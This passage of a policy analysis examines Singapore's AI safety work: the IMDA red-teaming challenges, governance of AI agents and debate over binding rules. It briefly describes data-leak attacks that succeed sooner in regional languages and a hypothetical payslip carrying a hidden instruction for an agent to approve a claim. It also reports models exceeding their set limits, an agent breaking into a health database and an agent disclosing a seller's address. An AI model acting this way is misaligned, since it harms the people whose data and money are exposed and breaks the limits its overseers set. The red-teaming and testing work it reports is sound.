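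*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises how the participants divided the work. Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili replies and wrote the section about them, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test, which the paper calls "extractive collaboration". Japan and Australia ran their own tests. The criticism is awkward for Teo, who has asked AI powers not to treat smaller countries as passive consumers. The next exercise, on AI agents, partly addressed it. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and their simulated tools. Singapore still led that part, while the United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity.

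### The red-teaming challenges

Singapore's other shared test looked at stereotypes in everyday use. In November 2024 IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts first identified the biases that mattered most in their own countries. Those from India added caste to the standard categories, and those from South Korea added physical appearance. The experts then questioned four models (Claude, Llama, Aya and Singapore's SEA-LION) in English and in a regional language, writing as ordinary users rather than attackers.

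The experts flagged 2,209 replies, and trained reviewers accepted 1,335 of them as biased. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were effective at drawing out biased answers. Regional languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of the accepted cases, and gender was the largest category of bias at 26.1 per cent. Another 308 people took part online that December and produced 1,887 more accepted cases.

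These percentages are shares of the failures that participants found. They leave out the questions that models answered well, so they do not measure how often a model stereotypes people in Thai. IMDA also reports that 86.1 per cent of the cases needed only one prompt, but the scoring system encouraged single prompts because they are easier to turn into a benchmark. The challenge still showed that such bias is easy to find without trickery, and it gave IMDA examples that a test written in North America would probably have missed.

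A second challenge, in 2026, drew more than 80 participants from 14 countries and tested whether apps leak protected data. According to early observations in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), the same prompt could fail once and then succeed, and apps tended to leak sooner in languages they were not tuned for. One participant needed more than an hour to extract the data in English but got it immediately in Khmer.

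### AI safety as a global public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who have not paid. The eradication of smallpox is a global public good because it protects people in every country, including countries that contributed nothing. Teo's slogan, "AI for the Public Good", instead refers to using AI to benefit society. A hospital's diagnostic model may do that even though the hospital can charge for it and turn patients away. AsiaOne's *Public good is Singapore's 'North Star' for its AI vision* (2026) reports that in September 2026 she said the slogan was a reminder of how profoundly AI would affect people, and that it mentioned the world because other countries could adopt solutions tried in Singapore.

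Teo argues that AI risks cross borders and no country can deal with them alone, so countries should pay for safety research and share the results. It is fair to summarize this as treating AI safety as a global public good, though she does not call it that in any of these speeches. Teo (2025) came closest in *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, where she spoke of "AI for the Global Good" and offered other countries Singapore's "frameworks, playbooks and digital public goods". IMDA officials wrote in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that AI should serve "the global public good". Both phrases refer to the benefits of AI.

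Published research fits the economist's definition of a public good well. If a laboratory in Singapore finds a better way to detect deepfakes and publishes it, everyone can use it. As with other public goods, each country is tempted to let the others pay. The Consensus lists what the world should study but not how countries should share the cost. In *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office*, Teo (2026) said that Singapore had committed S$1 billion to a national AI research plan that includes responsible AI.

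Tests are a less obvious fit. The institutes published the data from their ten-language tests, so others can repeat the exercise, but developers can also train on the questions. The safety of a particular product is largely private, because its maker can keep its filters and test results to itself.

Sharing research also does not address the other half of Teo's 2025 warning. Although one laboratory's discovery can help everyone, a careless release can harm everyone, and Bengio and colleagues note that the risks of open-weight models spread irreversibly once the models are released. A developer that takes an excessive risk keeps the profit while other people bear much of the harm, and better science does not change that, though it may show how large the risk is.

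### The air hub and the limits of a small state

Teo has used a comparison with aircraft to explain why a country that builds no frontier models should care about their safety. Teo (2026) said in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that "Boeing does not belong to us, neither does Airbus," but that Singapore still has to care how manufacturers build aircraft, how airlines maintain them and how controllers direct them. Otherwise it could not run an air hub or take responsibility for the millions of people who pass through it. A country that wants AI to be widely used has the same interest in how others build it.

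This is a good argument that Singapore has an interest, but a weaker one that it has influence. In aviation Singapore has both. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes, it barred the Boeing 737 MAX from flying in or out of the country. With AI, it could forbid a hospital to use a particular model, but it cannot easily stop residents from downloading one, and Teo admits that governments may depend on AI systems they "cannot fully inspect". Aviation also has international safety rules that AI lacks. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Teo was suggesting AI may eventually need a similar regime.

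In her May 2026 speech, Teo accepted that countries like Singapore may never control the frontier of AI development, but said small countries can act together to "influence international norms, standards and expectations". She sees the United Nations as the natural place for this because of its legitimacy and inclusiveness, and she wants it to make the growing number of national and international frameworks work together. Singapore has some experience here, having convened the UN's Forum of Small States more than 30 years ago. The forum has about 108 members.

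The joint tests and the Consensus support her on methods. Singapore supplied the software and much of the analysis for tests that included far larger economies, and it got American and Chinese developers to contribute to the Consensus. There is less evidence that small states can agree on politics. China has invited Singapore to join a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States leads a rival coalition, Pax Silica. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has no common position on either, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

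Small states may also want different norms than frontier researchers do. At the February panel, Teo advised ASEAN to start with "near and present dangers" such as abusive AI-generated images and cyber-attacks, because ministers would lose interest in a discussion that felt too theoretical. She is probably right about the ministers, but a coalition that starts there would at first put little pressure on developers to address loss of control.

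On the same panel, she rejected the common proposal that countries avoid over-dependence by keeping their AI entirely within their own borders. She said this was unachievable, gave "a false sense of security" and would cut countries off from the best systems. In Geneva that July, she said countries want "autonomy to make smart choices" about partners, suppliers and terms (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Response at the AI for Good*). SEA-LION shows why she thinks full independence is unrealistic, since the version in the 2024 red-teaming challenge was built on Google's Gemma 2. Because Google had released the weights, Singapore's engineers could adapt the model to the region's languages. Buying from several closed suppliers would make Singapore less dependent on any one of them, but Singapore still could not inspect their models.

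## The 2026 statements on AI agents, independent testing and binding rules

Singapore's guidance up to 2025 dealt mostly with AI systems that produce an answer for a person to act on. AI agents plan and take actions on a user's behalf, with limited or no human approval of each step. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)*, Teo (2025) described them as systems that "decide and take action", for example by scheduling meetings or writing and deploying code. Four months later, on 20 February 2026, she gave a keynote at the world AI summit in New Delhi on how to make agents trustworthy.

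### Why agents change the problem

In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo (2026) argued that agents' autonomy makes them useful but also creates new risk. When an unsupervised agent malfunctions, it acts on its mistake before anyone can catch it. A chatbot that misunderstands a rule on benefits gives a claimant wrong information, which the claimant may check, but an agent with the same misunderstanding can stop the payments. Teo herself used the example of benefits, saying that no government wants such mistakes "not just told to citizens but acted upon".

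Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish only about 90 per cent of ten-step tasks without a mistake, assuming its errors are independent.

Teo concluded that governments should shift from "reactive regulation" to "proactive preparation". She meant that the government should try agents itself before telling others how to use them, which it was doing in a test environment shared with Google. She also wanted it to publish guidance for companies and help build a market for assurance, meaning evidence, from tests, standards and independent checks, that a system is safe and reliable enough for its use.

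The laws Teo had relied on in 2024 can fairly be called "reactive", since most of them apply after somebody has been harmed. A government that wants to act earlier could also regulate earlier, but she did not propose that in the keynote.

### Three components of assurance, applied to one agent

Teo said that assurance for AI agents needs at least testing, standards and independent testers. A public agency might, for example, want an agent to handle wage support claims. The agent would read each application, look up the claimant's income, apply the rules, write to the claimant and order the payment.

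The agency first tests a copy of the agent that is not connected to the real payment system. It submits 1,000 invented claims with known correct decisions, and the agent gets 980 right. But the logs show that in 40 of those 980 cases, the agent opened the record of another person with a similar name, whose income happened to lead to the same decision. The agent's score is 98 per cent if all its correct decisions count, but 94 per cent if those 40 are excluded. This is why Teo wanted tests to cover "the in-between steps" as well as the output. She added that systems in which several agents work together will be even harder to test.

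The agency then has to decide whether 94 per cent is good enough. Without a shared standard, it chooses its own pass mark, as companies could with AI Verify in 2022. A standard with a single pass mark would probably not be enough, because refusing a claimant who needs the money is worse than overpaying someone by a week. A useful standard might set a stricter limit for wrongful refusals and require an officer's approval before the agent stops anyone's payments.

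Finally, the agency's own staff wrote the 1,000 claims, so the test covers only the problems they thought of. An outside tester might submit a payslip with a hidden instruction for the agent to approve the claim. Teo said that outside testers and auditors bring independence, add to an organisation's own skills and help to find its blind spots. They are less independent if the agency chooses them, pays them and can withhold a bad result.

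Teo expected companies to want this scrutiny, because those that can show their agents are safe would stand out from competitors. She called safety "a strategic competitive advantage". This is plausible when the customer is a bank or ministry whose staff can read a test report. The claimant has no such influence over companies, because the agency chose the agent for her.

On a panel the same day, Teo made this point herself by comparing AI to furniture. IKEA promises that it has tested a couch, perhaps by having it jumped on 25,000 times, so parents don't need to test it before their children jump on it. She said it was "quite unreasonable" to expect AI users to impose safety conditions on their own, since they cannot do so and do not decide what companies sell them.

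The comparison explains well why the maker should bear the burden, but a couch is much easier to test. Jumping on it tests most of what could break it, and the couch in the shop is the same as the one tested. An agent encounters situations its testers never tried, and it may behave differently after its developer updates the underlying model. Furniture makers in many countries also have a legal duty to sell safe products, so buyers rely on more than a company's promise. Teo seemed to accept this, since she went on to say that policymakers must work out where to make such requirements mandatory. In other areas, she thought industries might do better to agree on their own measures, and she mentioned a discussion at Davos about insurance schemes that would give developers a reason to be careful.

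### What Singapore built in 2026

Teo had launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* sets out its four steps:

- assess the risks and limit what the agent can do;
- make people accountable at critical points;
- apply technical controls throughout the agent's life;
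- inform and train the people who use it.

Teo told the New Delhi audience that the framework was not a complete solution and that IMDA would keep revising it in response to feedback. An update followed in May.

For the wage-support agent, the most important recommendation is that a human should review any high-stakes or irreversible action before it happens. An officer would therefore have to approve any decision to stop payments. But an officer who has approved 200 sound recommendations in a row may stop reading them closely. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI* lists this tendency, known as automation bias, among the risks the framework covers.

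IMDA announced three further measures on 14 October, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). One is a guide to testing agents, which tells organisations to identify the risks, design tests, analyse both the results and the logs, and then keep monitoring and retesting. Like Teo in February, IMDA wants testers to examine what an agent does throughout a task. Its chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that, while handling an online sale, gave the seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. A tester who checked only whether the sale went through would have missed these problems.

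The guide draws on the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which grew out of the 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot. IMDA's earlier Starter Kit included lessons from the pilot.

The next measure is an accreditation scheme for testing firms, which Teo had announced in May. The AI Verify Foundation examines a firm's technical ability, operations and finances, and accredits it for one year. The first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, each accredited only for particular kinds of test. Ng encouraged more experienced firms to apply. The scheme helps companies find a competent outside tester, but no company has to commission a test, and an agent tested by an accredited firm is not itself accredited.

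IMDA also set up a taskforce of more than 20 experts to strengthen the telecommunications and media sector against AI-enabled cyber-attacks. It should publish guidelines in the first half of 2027.

Of the three components in Teo's keynote, standards have made the least progress. Singapore has a method for testing agents and a few accredited testers, but the international standard it proposed in April covers how to run tests, and the agency could not use it to decide whether 94 per cent is good enough.

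### Parliament asks when guidance becomes law

The framework, the testing guide and the accreditation scheme are all voluntary. In October 2025, before the framework existed, opposition MP Andre Low asked how the government planned to regulate agents and whether it would take new legal powers. MDDI (2025) replied that many of the risks were "extensions of existing challenges", so existing guidelines and regulations applied. It said it was reviewing how to adapt them to more autonomous systems.

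This was Teo's 2024 argument against a general AI law, applied to a new technology. Agents make that argument even harder to sustain, because agents from several companies may interact in ways that make it impossible to tell which one caused a loss.

At the February panel, Teo also argued that requirements that are not well targeted could slow innovation and give citizens "a false promise", the impression that the government had protected them when it had not. Watermarks on AI-generated images, which she discussed on the same panel, show how that could happen. A law could require image generators to mark their output, but people who make abusive images would use tools that ignore the law. Viewers might then assume that any picture without a mark was real.

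Five days later Cai Yinzhou, an MP from Teo's own party, asked whether IMDA would mandate watermarks and content filters, given that Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing".

Teo did not oppose all legislation. She told the panel that Singapore had passed a law in 2025 requiring online services to remove harmful content once notified of it. A service can delete an abusive image without knowing how to make image generators safe, so the government did not have to wait for better science.

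In May 2026 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a change from a voluntary framework for agents to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no trigger. It answered that uses of agents and the appropriate safeguards were "still evolving", and that it would watch how each sector used agents, learn from other countries and adjust the framework. Lim also asked how people could hold anyone accountable when no rule required organisations to disclose that they were using an agent. The ministry pointed out that the framework recommends telling users this at the start.

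Alex Yeo, another MP from the governing party, tried again in July. The government had said in an update to its national AI strategy that it would "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", and he asked which thresholds would decide that. MDDI (2026) gave three factors: how an organisation deploys the technology, what kind of harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. The ministry set no thresholds for how much harm, or how large a gap in the law, would be enough. Yeo also asked whether the government would mandate human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those about jobs, and the ministry did not answer directly.

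The ministry wrote that many AI risks "are already addressed through existing legislation", but its main example, the "upcoming" Workplace Fairness Act, was also not yet in force.

The July answer suggested how guidance might become rules. The ministry wrote that guidelines for a sector may not be compulsory at first, but they give regulators useful feedback for later policy. When Cai asked in August about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses of agents, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July answer. In a later reply about AI in healthcare and services for children, MDDI repeated the same factors and described its transparency guidelines for chatbots as a voluntary baseline.

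Teo was more candid outside Parliament. Young (2026), in *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*, reports that on 21 July she told a business audience that the errors and safety issues of agents were "honestly not completely well understood". She said it would be "quite a long time" before anyone appreciated the full range of problems, which differed from the risks "we are used to". Her remarks are hard to reconcile with the ministry's view in 2025 that many of the risks from agents merely extended existing ones. They also give her a better reason to delay detailed rules, because nobody can target rules well at problems they do not yet understand.

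### September and October 2026: aviation, and stronger safeguards under study

On 17 September Teo wrote on LinkedIn that safeguards for advanced AI were still taking shape and would need more research and testing. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for slower development, and several developers had disclosed that their models had exceeded the limits set for them. Lee reports that Teo pointed to the thousands of standards and regulations for making and servicing aircraft and managing airports and airspace. She argued that neither passengers nor crew would board without them. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote.

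Teo had used aircraft before to explain why a small state should care about technology it does not make. In the post she used them to describe where AI regulation should end up, which goes further than her 2024 statement that Singapore had "no immediate plans" for a general AI law. Aviation rules are compulsory, and airlines cannot fly passengers in uncertified aircraft. The Singaporean work she listed, however, was AI Verify, the AI Safety Institute and the governance frameworks, none of which binds companies. She did not say when binding rules would be introduced or which would come first.

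She also took no position on a slowdown in the remarks that Lee reports. She wrote that safeguards "must keep pace" as AI grows more capable, which could mean speeding up the safeguards or slowing down the AI. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, was clearer nine days later. He told the UN General Assembly that it was "too late to call for a halt", according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). He proposed that countries consider a UN treaty on AI safeguards and said that rules "do not stop us or slow us down".

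That same week Singapore joined the European Union and about 20 other countries in a declaration calling for binding government oversight of frontier models instead of corporate self-regulation. Singapore therefore supports binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models while keeping its own guidance for users of agents voluntary. These positions are compatible, but Singapore gives up little by joining the declaration, because most of the developers the rules would bind are elsewhere.

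In October, Teo moved a little closer to rules in Singapore. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) reports that she called frontier developers' own safeguards important but insufficient, because criminals can turn to models that anyone can download. She also said that tests of powerful models would help show what limits to set for AI systems "regardless of how they are deployed". In July, her ministry had said the need for regulation depended on how organisations deployed the technology. Her October wording comes from a social media post and is not a new policy, but limits on the models themselves would be a substantial change.

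On 6 October, after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health database, Teo told Parliament that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as systems become more autonomous (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). She said no Singapore agency had reported a cyber-attack by an unsupervised agent.

The next day, a senior minister of state in her ministry told MPs that the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks and systems" (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*). The ministry had given Low almost the same sentence a year earlier. It had since published a framework and learned a good deal about testing, but its account of the legal question had barely changed.

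The announcements that followed did not include a bill. On 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, which he compared to how the aviation industry learns from near misses. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he said some serious failures may not trigger existing reporting requirements. Interested countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to share.

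A week later an MP proposed a national registry in which anyone could verify an agent's identity and what it was authorised to do. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, supported the aim but said the government would first build on industry standards and then assess whether it needed a registry. The financial regulator is developing a system that checks an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through and keeps a record for auditors. When Teo spoke in San Francisco on 17 November, the news was about American restrictions on chip exports (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

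### Is voluntary guidance too weak for agents?

The case for binding rules is stronger for agents than it was for chatbots. Laws that punish harm afterwards are less useful when an agent can empty an account or publish a medical record within seconds, because a court cannot make the record private again. Voluntary guidance works best on organisations that were already careful. The person an agent harms is often not the customer who chose it, so the commercial advantage Teo described gives that person little protection.

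Teo would reply that a premature rule protects no one. If Parliament required every agent to pass a safety test in 2027, companies would have to use tests that IMDA is still developing. Some agents would pass and then fail in use, after the certificate had led the public to trust them more. Her admission that nobody fully understands the risks strengthens this argument.

But her reply applies only to rules that depend on immature science. Compulsory incident reporting does not depend on it, and neither do some duties specific to agents. Parliament could require organisations to tell people when they are dealing with an agent, keep logs of what it does and name a person who answers for it. The framework already recommends disclosure and clear accountability.

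Compulsory human review, which Yeo asked for in July, is a harder case. If officers approve whatever the agent recommends, the rule would give claimants the false promise that Teo warned about. A law would therefore need to cover how many cases an officer handles and whether she has the time and authority to overrule the agent. Singapore could use its trials in public services to work out those limits.
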